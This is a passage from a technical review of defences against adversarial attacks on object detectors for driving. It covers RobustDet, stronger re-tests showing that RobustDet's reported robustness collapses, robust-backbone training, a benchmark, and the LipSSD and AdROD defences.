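$$0.9\,\theta_1 + 0.1\,\theta_2 = (-1.8,\, 3.7,\, -1.8)$$

The pole gives −1.8 + 7.4 − 1.8 = 3.8 and the wall gives only 0.2, so the detector gets both right.

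Now an attacker with a budget of 0.5 darkens the middle pixel of the pole and brightens the other two, which makes it (1.5, 1.5, 1.5). If the AID recognises the attack and outputs (0.1, 0.9), the filter becomes

$$0.1\,\theta_1 + 0.9\,\theta_2 = (-0.2,\, 1.3,\, -0.2)$$

and the output is 1.35, so the detector still finds the pole. With the filter for clean images, the output would have been 0.15, and the detector would have missed it.

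However, the filter for attacked images is cruder and gives 1.8 for the unattacked wall, which is a false detection. An ordinary detector has to use one filter for both cases, so it has one weakness or the other. RobustDet can avoid both, as long as the AID classifies the image correctly.

### Rebuilding the clean image (CFR)

An optional third part, consistent features with reconstruction (CFR), encourages the detector during training to give an attacked image features like those of the clean one, which choosing different filters does not ensure by itself. CFR has a similar aim to feature alignment, but it compares images rather than features.

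CFR borrows from variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a probability distribution and then rebuild the image from it. Dong and colleagues insert it into the VGG16 backbone after a layer called conv4_3. Two extra layers predict a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each feature. Training draws random features $z$ from the normal distribution with these values, and a network $G$ tries to turn them back into the clean image:

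$$L_{\text{re}} = \|G(z) - x\|^2, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$$

$\Sigma$ contains the variances $\sigma^2$. The target $x$ is the clean image even when the input is its attacked version. Features from both versions have to produce the same picture, so training pushes them closer together. This effect is indirect, because two different sets of features could in principle produce the same picture.

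The detector could avoid the randomness by shrinking every $\sigma$ to zero. A second loss discourages this:

$$L_{\text{kld}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{2N}\big(-\log \sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1\big)$$

$N$ is the number of features. One with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 adds nothing to the sum. If its variance shrinks to 0.01, it adds 1.8, divided by $N$. The complete training loss is

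$$L = \beta\,(L_{\text{det}} + a L_{\text{aid}}) + b L_{\text{re}} + c L_{\text{kld}}$$

where $L_{\text{det}}$ is the ordinary detection loss and the weights are $\beta = 0.75$, $a = 3$, $b = 0.16$ and $c = 5$. After training, the detector uses $\mu$ directly as its features, so its output is not random.

### Results on VOC and COCO

Dong and colleagues started from an SSD already trained on clean images and then trained it against 20-step PGD with a budget of 8. They compared the result with MTD, from Zhang and Wang, and CWAT, from Chen and colleagues. The figures are mAP in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

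| Detector | VOC, clean | VOC, classification attack | VOC, localisation attack | COCO, clean | COCO, classification attack | COCO, localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SSD | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 42.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 24.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| CWAT | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 23.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 |
| RobustDet without CFR | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 36.7 | 20.6 | 19.4 |
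| RobustDet with CFR | 74.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 19.0 |

RobustDet lost only 2 to 3 points of clean accuracy on VOC and beat both earlier methods by a wide margin under attack. On COCO, it lost 5 to 6 points of clean accuracy. The classification attack still reduced its score by over a third on VOC and by almost half on COCO.

The comparison somewhat overstates RobustDet's advantage, because the figures for MTD and CWAT match those in earlier papers, where the detectors had different starting points and training. MTD and CWAT each lost about 24 points on clean VOC images relative to the standard SSDs in those papers, while Dong and colleagues list losses of 29.5 and 26.2. MTD was also trained from scratch, on one-step attacks and without clean images. RobustDet's training batches have to include clean images, because the AID needs both clean and attacked images to learn to tell them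 apart.

Dong and colleagues do not report a test of an SSD with ordinary filters and otherwise the same training, which would show how much of the gain comes from switching filters. The closest comparison is in the supplement, where RobustDet also outperforms MTD on two other detectors, so its advantage is not limited to SSD. On Faster R-CNN, RobustDet scored 67.9% on clean images and 26.5% under the classification attack, compared with 53.7% and 8.8% for MTD. On YOLOX, a newer one-stage detector, it scored 79.5% and 32.3%, compared with 64.2% and 18.1% for MTD.

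RobustDet was also more confident in its detections than MTD. On clean images, its boxes typically had a confidence of around 0.95, compared with 0.7 for MTD. Under attack, its confidence fell to between 0.65 and 0.7, compared with about 0.6 for MTD. A driving system that discards boxes below a fairly high confidence threshold would therefore lose more objects under attack than these mAP figures suggest.

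Training took 18 hours to reach a loss similar to the one MTD reached in 44. Dong and colleagues give no detection times, but the AAconv layers can't start until the AID has set their filters, and that delay could matter in a vehicle.

### What each part adds

Dong and colleagues removed individual loss terms and repeated the VOC tests. Chen and colleagues built the class-wise attack below from their class-weighted loss. The DAG attack ran for 150 steps.

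| Version of RobustDet | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Class-wise attack | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No CFR, no AID loss | 74.9 | 37.3 | 44.9 | 37.9 | 51.8 |
| No CFR | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 52.0 |
| CFR, but no reconstruction loss | 74.6 | 27.5 | 41.8 | 28.6 | 55.9 |
| Full version | 74.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 56.6 |

The AID loss added 4.2 points under the classification attack but almost nothing under the localisation attack or DAG. RobustDet had most of its robustness without this loss. In that version, the AID still set the filter weights but was not trained explicitly to separate clean images from attacked ones, so it is unclear how much of RobustDet's success depends on recognising attacks.

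CFR raised the score under attack by 3.9 to 5.6 points but lowered the score on clean images by 0.6 points. CFR needs the reconstruction loss. Without that loss, the detector scored 14 points lower under the classification attack than one with no CFR. The position of CFR also mattered. Under the same attack, the detector scored 41.8% with CFR one convolutional block earlier, after conv3_3, and 42.6% with CFR one block later, after conv5_3. Both scores are hardly better than without CFR.

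Under the classification attack, CFR lowered the scores for cars and buses, two classes that matter for driving, though the average does not show this. In the supplement's results for each class, the score for cars fell from 60.6% to 53.9% and the score for buses from 58.6% to 52.5%. CFR raised the score for people from 50.7% to 55.6% and for bicycles from 48.9% to 53.5%, but some of the largest gains were for animals, such as cats, which went from 44.7% to 62.7%. An engineer who cared mainly about vehicles might do better to leave CFR out.

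On COCO, CFR lowered every score in the results above. Dong and colleagues suggest that VGG16 is too small to learn reconstruction for 80 categories. They tested this on a subset of COCO with only the 20 VOC categories, where CFR raised the score under the classification attack from 6.4% to 7.2% and lowered the clean score from 13.3% to 11.7%. This is weak support, because the gain is under a point and they don't explain in the supplement why the clean scores are so far below the 36% that RobustDet reached on the full dataset.

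The diagnosis held up better. When Dong and colleagues repeated the loss-change experiment on RobustDet, training on one kind of image changed the loss on the other by less than 0.1 on average, and the gradients for the two kinds were almost at right angles. RobustDet seems to have reduced the conflict. But a detector can do this by learning to tell the two kinds of training image apart, and an attacker can produce images that belong to neither kind.

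### Estimating the strength of an attack

There is evidence that this happens even when the attacker doesn't target the AID. *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* reports that Cheng and colleagues found RobustDet performs poorly against PGD attacks of only two or three steps. Dong and colleagues had tested only 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps.

More steps normally make an attack stronger, so it is odd for a detector to withstand 20 steps and fail against two. The AID may not clearly recognise a milder attack because it was trained on 20-step ones. In the pole example, an evenly split AID output of (0.5, 0.5) would give the filter (−1, 2.5, −1). The filter's output for the attacked pole would then be 0.75, and the detector would miss the pole.

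Cheng and colleagues responded with the Adversarial Intensity Aware Robust Detector (AIAD). Its discriminator classifies images as clean, weakly attacked or strongly attacked. To train it, they attack each image twice with PGD, once on the classification loss and once on the localisation loss, and keep the version with the higher loss, as MTD does. Intensity here depends on the number of steps, so a two-step attack and a 20-step attack with the same budget can fall into different groups. The detector then mixes its filters based on the discriminator's estimate, much as in AAconv.

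*Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists AIAD's results alongside those of the other methods. On VOC, AIAD scored 77.2% on clean images, 0.3 points below a standard SSD. Compared with RobustDet with CFR, it scored 5.2 points higher under the classification attack (51.1%) but 1.2 points lower under the localisation attack (47.9%).

The improvement on COCO was smaller. AIAD scored 37.7% on clean images, 20.1% under the classification attack and 19.7% under the localisation attack. Liang and colleagues compare these scores with those of RobustDet with CFR, which does worse on COCO than the version without CFR. AIAD leads the CFR version under the classification attack, but the version without CFR scored higher than AIAD, at 20.6%. Their comparison also doesn't list separate results for two- and three-step attacks, even though AIAD was meant to fix a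 weakness to these attacks.

*Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* describes two other attempts to resolve the conflict. Jung and colleagues separate the features that clean and attacked images share from those specific to each, then adjust the shared features of attacked images with a "feature calibrator". This is close to deviation calibration as defined here. The review reports good results on clean images and against attacks not used in training, including DAG and the class-wise attack. Yang and colleagues' detector, like RobustDet, chooses filters for each image, and it adds a module that removes the perturbation. It beat RobustDet on VOC, but it needs separate modules for each type of attack, and a vehicle cannot know which type it will face.

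### Fooling the discriminator

The obvious way to attack RobustDet is to make the AID choose the wrong filters. In the pole example, the detector would miss the pole if the AID mistook an attacked image for a clean one, and would report a pole on a plain wall if the AID mistook a clean image for an attacked one. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that wrong weights would be "a disaster for the model".

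The AID loss is their remedy, and they tested it only by removing it, which made the detector do worse under the classification and class-wise attacks. This shows that the loss helps against attacks aimed at the detector's output, but not how well the AID withstands an attack aimed at the AID itself. They also don't say whether their white-box attacks computed gradients through the AID or treated the filter weights as fixed. If the weights were fixed, the attacks did not account for the AID, on which the rest of the defence depends.

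An adaptive attacker could search for an image $x'$ within the budget that maximises

$$L_{\text{det}}(x') - \lambda\, JS\big(D(x')\,\|\,D(x)\big)$$

The first term makes the detections worse. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the AID's output close to its output for the clean image. Standard PGD can optimize both terms together, as long as the gradient passes through the AID.

The attacker must now fool both the detector and the AID within one budget, which favours RobustDet, because a perturbation that the AID classifies as clean may do less damage. But damaging the detector may take little of that budget. In Zhang and Wang's tests, a budget of only 2 almost disabled the undefended SSD. If RobustDet's filters for clean images are that fragile, an attacker with a budget of 8 has plenty left for deceiving the AID.

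A simple way to measure this risk is to attack the images but force the detector to use the filters for clean ones. The resulting mAP would show how much protection remains when the AID is wrong. Dong and colleagues did not report this result, and when Li and colleagues later re-tested RobustDet, they found it easy to evade.

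## What stronger attacks showed about earlier robustness claims

Dong and colleagues reported an mAP of 41.5% for RobustDet under a classification attack on VOC. When Li and colleagues attacked the same trained detector with the same budget but smaller steps, its mAP was 0.7%, compared with 1.3% for an SSD with no defence. MTD and CWAT were more robust in the re-test, but neither was clearly better than plain adversarial training.

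### The same budget in smaller steps

Li and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of each detector and used 20-step PGD with a budget of 8, computing the gradient through the whole detector. They ran separate attacks on the classification loss, the localisation loss and the class-weighted loss from CWAT.

Li and colleagues mainly changed the attack's step size. They report that the earlier papers had used only FGSM and PGD with steps as large as the whole perturbation budget. They tried steps of a tenth, a quarter, a half and all of the budget, and chose a quarter (2 out of 255) because it did the most damage. They used the released code and weights for RobustDet, which they call AARD, and trained MTD and CWAT themselves.

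The table shows mAP on VOC for SSD, in percent. The reported figures for plain adversarial training come from Zhang and Wang.

| Training | Clean, reported | Clean, re-tested | Classification attack, reported | Classification attack, re-tested | Localisation attack, reported | Localisation attack, re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 38.7 | 54.8 | 18.3 | 20.7 | 27.2 | 37.7 |
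| MTD | 48.0 | 55.3 | 29.1 | 19.6 | 31.9 | 38.1 |
| CWAT | 51.3 | 54.2 | 22.4 | 21.0 | 36.7 | 38.5 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 75.4 | 41.5 | 0.7 | 45.2 | 3.9 |

Only RobustDet collapsed, falling from a reported 42.4% to 1.0% under the class-weighted attack. Its clean score matches that of the version without CFR, the reconstruction module, so the table may not cover the version with CFR.

CWAT's scores changed by less than 3 points. MTD's score fell by 9.5 points under the classification attack but rose on the other two measures, so the stronger attack can't be the only cause of the changes. Li and colleagues started from an SSD already trained on clean images, while Zhang and Wang trained from scratch. Li and colleagues' version of MTD may also differ from the original, because their formula takes the larger of the two task losses for each object, whereas Zhang and Wang chose one attack for the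 whole image. Chen and colleagues had already got only 22.1% from their own version of MTD.

The row for plain adversarial training may matter most. Zhang and Wang's baseline scored 38.7% on clean images, which made MTD look 9 points better. With Li and colleagues' training, the same baseline scored 54.8% and MTD's advantage disappeared. On Faster R-CNN, plain adversarial training scored 19.0% under the classification attack, compared with 18.2% for MTD and 19.1% for CWAT.

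Papers still cite RobustDet's original scores. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), for example, describes RobustDet as more accurate than MTD and CWAT on both clean and attacked images.

### How a test attack can miss a weakness

Smaller steps can make an attack stronger because they let it try more pixel values. With a budget of 8 and steps of 8, a pixel that starts at its original value can only be shifted by −8, 0 or +8. With steps of 2 there are nine possible shifts, and the model's weakness may lie at one that the larger steps skip.

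Suppose a detector's loss depends on the change $\delta$ to a single pixel. The loss rises as the change grows, but beyond 5 the defence starts to recognise the attack and the loss falls again:

$$L(\delta) = \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if } 0 \le \delta \le 5 \\ 10 - \delta & \text{if } 5 < \delta \le 8 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian when the loss exceeds 3. An attack that takes steps of 8 moves from 0 to 8, where the loss is 2. The gradient there points back, so the next step returns to 0, and the attack repeats this cycle without succeeding, however many steps it takes. With steps of 2, it moves to 2, 4 and 6, then alternates between 4 and 6. The loss is 4 at both points, so the detector misses the pedestrian.

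Li and colleagues give roughly this explanation for RobustDet. Its discriminator (AID) recognised only large perturbations, and several small updates could get past it. The earlier finding by Cheng and colleagues that RobustDet did badly against PGD of two or three steps fits this explanation. The attack had no term aimed at the AID, so an attacker didn't need the two-part objective described in the previous section.

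Under attack, RobustDet was about as weak as an SSD with no defence. This suggests that when the AID mistakes an attacked image for a clean one, RobustDet uses filters suited to clean images, and that those filters have little robustness of their own. The same filters may explain its high accuracy on clean images.

An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Winter and colleagues tested TOG, the attack on objectness from 2020, on two implementations of YOLOv3. It cut mAP from 78.7% to 1.9% on the implementation that came with the attack, but only from 75.8% to 59.5% on the other. AFOG, a newer attack on transformer detectors, reduced DETR's mAP to 13.2%, but mAP was 66.6% when they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions. Neither the second YOLOv3 nor the resized images involved a defence, but a developer who had added one could easily have credited it with the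 higher mAP.

### Starting from a robust backbone

CWAT and RobustDet started from networks trained on clean images, as did MTD in the re-test. Li and colleagues think this is a mistake, because adversarial training needs a lot of data and detection datasets are small. Their recipe moves part of the adversarial training to ImageNet, a large classification dataset:

1. Take a backbone that has already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet, and build an ordinary detector on it.
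2. Train the whole detector on attacked detection images, using the same "free" adversarial training as CWAT, again with four uses of each batch.
3. Use the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001 for the heads and a tenth of that, 0.00001, for the backbone.
4. For Faster R-CNN on VOC, train for 24 epochs and divide the learning rates by ten after epochs 16 and 20.

This recipe leaves the detector's design unchanged. With it, plain adversarial training of Faster R-CNN scored 69.7% on clean VOC images, up from 58.5%. Its score rose from 19.0% to 32.2% under the classification attack and from 40.3% to 51.8% under the localisation attack. With the same recipe, MTD and CWAT scored 30.8% and 32.2% under the classification attack, so the starting weights mattered far more than the choice of training attack.

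The low learning rate protects what the backbone has already learned. When the backbone trained at the full rate with AdamW, the score under the classification attack fell to 21.2%, barely above the 20.0% from a backbone with only clean training. When Li and colleagues froze the backbone completely, the detector still reached 30.0%, so a backbone never trained on attacked detection images provided nearly all of the benefit.

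They then tried the recipe on COCO with a budget of 4 and three kinds of detector: Faster R-CNN, FCOS (a one-stage detector without anchors) and DN-DETR (a transformer detector). ConvNeXt-T is a newer backbone of about the same size as ResNet-50. The figures are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, first on clean images and then under the classification attack:

| Training | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
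|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ResNet-50 | 62.2 / 0.1 | 60.9 / 1.4 | 61.9 / 0.2 |
| Adversarial, clean ResNet-50 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 44.8 / 18.4 |
| Adversarial, robust ResNet-50 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 49.1 / 27.7 |
| Adversarial, robust ConvNeXt-T | 55.4 / 32.4 | 53.8 / 31.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

Robust backbones improved every detector on both measures. But the best detectors still scored 7 to 10 points lower on clean images than the standard versions, and they lost another 20 or more points even under an attack half as large as the one used on VOC.

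As with MTD, small objects remained a serious weakness. With the robust ResNet-50, average precision under attack, using the stricter measure over several IoU thresholds, was 5% to 7% for small objects and 22% to 27% for large ones. The attacks mainly made detectors miss objects or detect objects where there was only background. Li and colleagues did not test on road scenes.

The recipe takes little computation if it starts from one of the publicly available robust backbones. Producing a robust backbone takes three or four times as much computation as ordinary pre-training. Free adversarial training then takes about as much computation as standard training, because each backward pass updates both the weights and the perturbation. Ordinary ten-step PGD training needs eleven backward passes per update and did no better, with 68.9% on clean VOC images and 32.4% under the classification attack.

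Reusing each batch twice instead of four times raised clean accuracy on VOC from 69.7% to 75.7%, which is 4.7 points below the standard detector, but lowered the score under the classification attack from 32.2% to 25.7%. This may be a better trade-off for a vehicle that is rarely attacked, and it still made the detector more robust than the older methods did.

### Why the backbone matters more than the head

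In the COCO results, the three detectors score within 2.5 points of one another under attack when they share the robust ResNet-50 backbone, even though their heads are very different. Changing the backbone to ConvNeXt-T raises those scores by 4.3 to 6.9 points. Part of this gain could come from ConvNeXt-T being a better network, since clean accuracy also rises.

Li and colleagues also compared two versions of ConvNeXt-T that differed only in their adversarial pre-training. Under AutoAttack, one classified 44.4% of ImageNet images correctly and the other 48.8%. Faster R-CNN scored 29.8% under attack with the less robust version and 32.4% with the more robust one, and the other two detectors showed similar gains.

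Their explanation is that feature deviation grows from layer to layer, so by the time it reaches the heads, it may be too large for training the heads to correct. To check this, they split a ResNet-50 classifier into a shallow half and a deep half with about the same number of weights, then trained one half adversarially and froze the other. Training the shallow half gave 38.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 9.9% for the deep half. Because the test used a classifier and both halves belonged to the backbone, it supports early correction more directly than it supports the comparison with detection heads.

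Li and colleagues applied this finding by adding three blocks to the ConvNeXt-T backbone and making the heads smaller to compensate. All three detectors became slightly more accurate, with gains of 0.8 to 1.6 points under the classification attack, and ran at least as fast as before.

### Common measures and transfer to newer detectors

Attacks are hard to compare when papers measure them differently. Winter and colleagues found that even the meaning of $\epsilon$ differs between attacks. EBAD and CAA both change labels, but $\epsilon$ limits the total change to a pixel in EBAD and only the change at each step in CAA. OSFD, which distorts the network's features and can cause any kind of error, changed pixels by up to 7 when $\epsilon$ was set to 5.

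Their benchmark, from February 2026, uses detectors trained on COCO and tests them on VOC 2007. Alongside mAP it reports three other measures:

- $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ is average precision with all classes merged into one, so it shows whether the detector still finds objects, whatever it calls them.
- The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly.
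- LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person by comparing their features in a separate network.

If an attack makes a detector label four of ten cars as buses and leaves the boxes and scores alone, $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ does not change but CSR falls from 100% to 60%. EBAD had a similar effect on YOLOv3, cutting CSR by 51.0% and $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ by 19.5%. Hiding four of the ten cars would also reduce CSR to 60%, so CSR is informative only alongside $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$. It depends on localisation failures, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of them.

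An attack with a smaller pixel budget can be more visible, as measured by LPIPS. OSFD had the smallest maximum change to any pixel, at 7, but its LPIPS distance was 0.19. EBAD had a budget of 10 and an LPIPS distance of 0.11.

For transfer, Winter and colleagues made attacks on one detector and tried them on others. These are the relative falls in mAP, in percent, under OSFD:

| Target | Backbone | Attack made on YOLOv3 | Attack made on Faster R-CNN | Attack made on Mask R-CNN |
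|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T (transformer) | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 |
| DINO | Swin-L (transformer) | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

The table supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion about transformer-based detectors in general. DETR, which has a transformer head, and Mask R-CNN, tested here with a transformer backbone, both lost more than three-quarters of their mAP. Only DINO resisted, and it also has the largest backbone and the highest clean accuracy. YOLOX, a convolutional network, lost only about 10% to 12% under the weaker attacks, CAA and EBAD.

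The attack made on Mask R-CNN hurt DINO the most, which has a related backbone. Li and colleagues also found that attacks transfer more easily between detectors that share a backbone than between those that share a head. An attacker who guesses the backbone may therefore do much better than in these tests. The benchmark did not include a white-box attack on DINO.

### Which attacks to train on

Winter and colleagues also fine-tuned YOLOv3 on VOC images attacked in different ways. These are mAP figures in percent for some of the mixtures. CAA and EBAD are at their strongest settings in the study, 30 and 50:

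| Training images | Clean | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| Half OSFD, half EBAD | 71.9 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

The 75/25 mixture did best overall. It kept almost all the protection that OSFD training gave against OSFD and added 11.3 points against EBAD, while losing half a point of clean accuracy. This is probably because the two attacks cause different errors, so training on each covers cases that the other leaves out. Adding clean images helped little. A detector trained only on CAA images scored 53.0% under OSFD. When three-quarters of the training images were clean, clean accuracy rose by about 2 points, but the score under OSFD fell to 23.0%.

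These scores are far higher than the 32% that Li and colleagues reached, but the two are not comparable. Winter and colleagues trained on images from attacks on the undefended detector, rather than generating new attacks as it learned, and they do not say whether they recomputed the test attacks for each trained detector. At least some of those attacks may have been poorly matched to the detector being tested, because the one trained on the 75/25 mixture scored 73.7% under a milder CAA attack, more than its 73.0% on clean images. The mixture probably helps against attacks prepared on another model, but the figures don't show how well it would work against attacks designed for the trained detector.

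### What a convincing test needs

Detectors have no standard set of attacks as established as AutoAttack is for classifiers. Li and colleagues did not use AutoAttack because it is slow on detectors and includes attacks designed only for classification. Their 20-step PGD is a stronger test than earlier ones, but a better attack could still lower their scores.

The failures so far suggest that, before claiming robustness, a developer should attack the finished detector with the gradient passing through every part of the defence, try several step sizes, and report the most damaging. FGAA's results showed that a defence with an extra module also needs an attack aimed at that module. An attack is broken if the detector scores higher under attack than on clean images, or if the score stays high when the budget is large enough to replace the whole image.

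When a new method is compared with plain adversarial training, both should use the same backbone, starting weights and training time. Otherwise, the new method may look better because it had a better starting point. Tests for driving should also include attacks that only hide objects. The benchmark by Winter and colleagues has no such attacks because no recent whole-image version had public code. It also leaves out patch attacks, which need different measures of how much they change the image.

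### Limiting how far the output can move

A robust backbone still depends on the attacks used to train it. *LipSSD*, published in July 2026, instead restricts the network itself so that a small change to the image can cause only a limited change in the class scores.

The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ is the smallest number $K$ for which

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le K\,\|\delta\|_2$$

holds for every input $x$ and every change $\delta$. The double bars with a 2 stand for the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values.

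The three-input detector from the first section had the score $s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$. Its Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{4 + 9 + 1} \approx 3.74$. FGSM changed each input by 0.1, a perturbation with an L2 norm of $0.1\sqrt{3} \approx 0.173$. A perturbation of that size can change the score by at most 3.74 × 0.173 ≈ 0.65, and FGSM changed it by 0.6.

The constants of a network's layers multiply, as in the limit that Xu, Huang and Pan used for feature alignment. Three layers with constants of 2, 3 and 1.5 can enlarge a change at most ninefold, so a perturbation of size 0.1 moves the output by no more than 0.9. If every layer has a constant of 1, the same perturbation moves the output by no more than 0.1, however deep the network is. The limit can be far larger than the actual change. If one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next does the reverse, each has a constant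 of 2 and the product is 4, but the two layers together leave the input unchanged.

LipSSD rebuilds most of an SSD from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its convolutions keep signals at the same scale in nearly all directions, instead of only limiting the direction that grows most, because a network that shrinks signals at every layer is hard to train. It also replaces the usual activation and most of the pooling. The box-prediction head is unconstrained. A variant, SLipSSD, allows a larger constant to improve accuracy on clean images.

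The VOC tests used 40-step PGD, DAG and the three TOG attacks, which hide, invent and relabel objects. The figures are mAP in percent. The first three rows are for an L2 budget of 3 without adversarial training, and the others are for a budget of 5.

| Detector | Budget | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Hiding objects | Relabelling objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 3 | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
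| SLipSSD | 3 | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 19.5 | 40.0 |
| LipSSD | 3 | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 | 52.0 |
| SLipSSD | 5 | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| SSD with MTD | 5 | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD with MTD | 5 | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

Without adversarial training, LipSSD was much more robust than SSD but lost 22 points on clean images. An ordinary SSD with MTD easily beat SLipSSD alone at the larger budget. Combining the two helped against attacks not used in training. The gain was up to 15 points against relabelling, which is the figure in the abstract, and 1.6 points against attacks that hide objects, which matter more on the road. The combination did slightly worse than MTD alone against the two attacks used in training.

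The results on KITTI were better, without any adversarial training:

| Detector | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Hiding objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |

SLipSSD lost no clean accuracy. KITTI has only three classes here, which may make it easier for a constrained network. The same approach worked on FCOS, where clean accuracy on KITTI fell from 78.7% to 74.7% and the score under the classification attack rose from 35.1% to 69.0%.

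But the KITTI budget was very small. An L2 norm of 1, spread evenly over a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with values from 0 to 1, changes each value by about 0.14 on the 0–255 scale. An attacker can concentrate the change in one place, and this budget was enough to ruin the ordinary SSD's performance, but it is not comparable with a budget of 8 for every pixel. At an L2 budget of 3, LipSSD still scored 64.9% against an attack designed to hide objects, compared with 1.6% for SSD.

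LipSSD takes about twice as long to train, but detection is no slower. A harder problem is that its constraints prevent it from starting with ordinary pre-trained weights. Until someone trains a suitable backbone on ImageNet, it can't use the pre-training that Li and colleagues found so valuable.

### From a bound to a certificate

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget can change a particular result. A Lipschitz bound can provide a certificate for a classifier. Suppose a classifier has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and scores "pedestrian" 0.5 higher than any other class. The gap between two scores can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the size of the perturbation, so no perturbation smaller than $0.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.35$ can change the predicted class.

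Limiting how much an attack can change a detector's class scores does not by itself limit how much it can change the final boxes. Suppose two overlapping boxes have scores of 0.81 and 0.80, one around the whole pedestrian and the other around only the upper body. NMS keeps the first. If an attack lowers its score by 0.02, NMS keeps the second instead, and the reported position jumps. Similarly, a small drop in score can remove a box that barely passes the confidence threshold. In LipSSD, the coordinates themselves can also move without a known limit, because the box head is unconstrained.

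*LipSSD* therefore claims no certificate of robustness. As with any other defence, its robustness was measured by attacking it, so the results need the same independent re-testing that RobustDet failed.

Certificates for detectors exist, but in limited forms. Median smoothing covers both boxes and classes, but it runs the detector about 2,000 times on noisy copies of each image, which would take 40 seconds if each run took 20 ms and they ran one after another. Other researchers have certified a detector for airport runways, but only on image crops of 128 by 128 pixels.

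## AdROD and defences against printed patches on the road

AdROD, published in August 2026, defends against printed patches, such as a pattern stuck on a stop sign. It uses random numbers to generate new versions of the detector for each frame, so the attacker cannot know in advance which versions the patch has to fool.

### Why whole-image training may not cover patches

Suppose a patch covers 1% of an image with 1.8 million inputs and changes each of its 18,000 inputs by 150. The changes add up to 2.7 million, less than the 14.4 million for a training image that uses the full budget of 8 on every input. But each change in the patch is almost 19 times as large as any in training, and all of them fall on the object that the detector has to find.

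Whether robustness to small changes carries over to patches depends on the detector. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the robust-backbone recipe from the previous section against a patch made to hide people. Under attack, the recipe raised AP for people from 37.3% to 56.1% with Faster R-CNN and from 2.4% to 23.5% with DN-DETR. It lowered AP from 53.9% to 29.9% with FCOS, so this training can make a detector easier to fool with a patch.

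### Generating a new detector from random numbers

AdROD uses a hypernetwork, a network whose outputs are the weights of another network. Each new list of random numbers produces a different detector. An ordinary hypernetwork for YOLO-small would need 635 million parameters, about 88 times as many as the detector itself. AdROD instead keeps the trained weights $\Theta$ of each layer and generates only a correction to them:

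$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

If $\Theta$ has $b$ rows and $a$ columns, then $B$ has $b$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $a$ columns. AdROD sets $r$, called the rank, to 4. For a 256 × 512 layer, a full set of new weights would contain 131,072 numbers. $B$ and $A$ together contain 4 × (256 + 512) = 3,072, or 2.3% as many.

This shrinks the generator to about 10 million parameters, or 1.6% of the size of an ordinary hypernetwork, the percentage given in the abstract of *AdROD*. The generator is still larger than the detector it modifies, YOLO-small, which has about 7 million parameters by the same figures.

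AdROD trains only on clean images. Its loss function penalises detection errors and generated detectors whose weights are too similar. AdROD also gives each detector its own copy of the image, with the pixels shuffled within each 4-by-4 block. The random numbers that determine the detector's weights also determine the shuffle, and the detector learns to detect objects in images shuffled that way. The shuffling also disrupts the patch's pattern.

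With ten detectors, varying both the weights and the shuffling reduced the success rate of a stop-sign patch to 19.5%, compared with 72.8% for the undefended detector. Varying only the weights gave 61.3%, and varying only the shuffling gave 49.8%. However, the combined version lowered mAP on clean images from 56.2% to 42.4%. It kept every object that any of the ten detectors reported, so their false alarms added up, and the shuffling also made them miss some real objects.

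### AdROD-I: looking for disagreement

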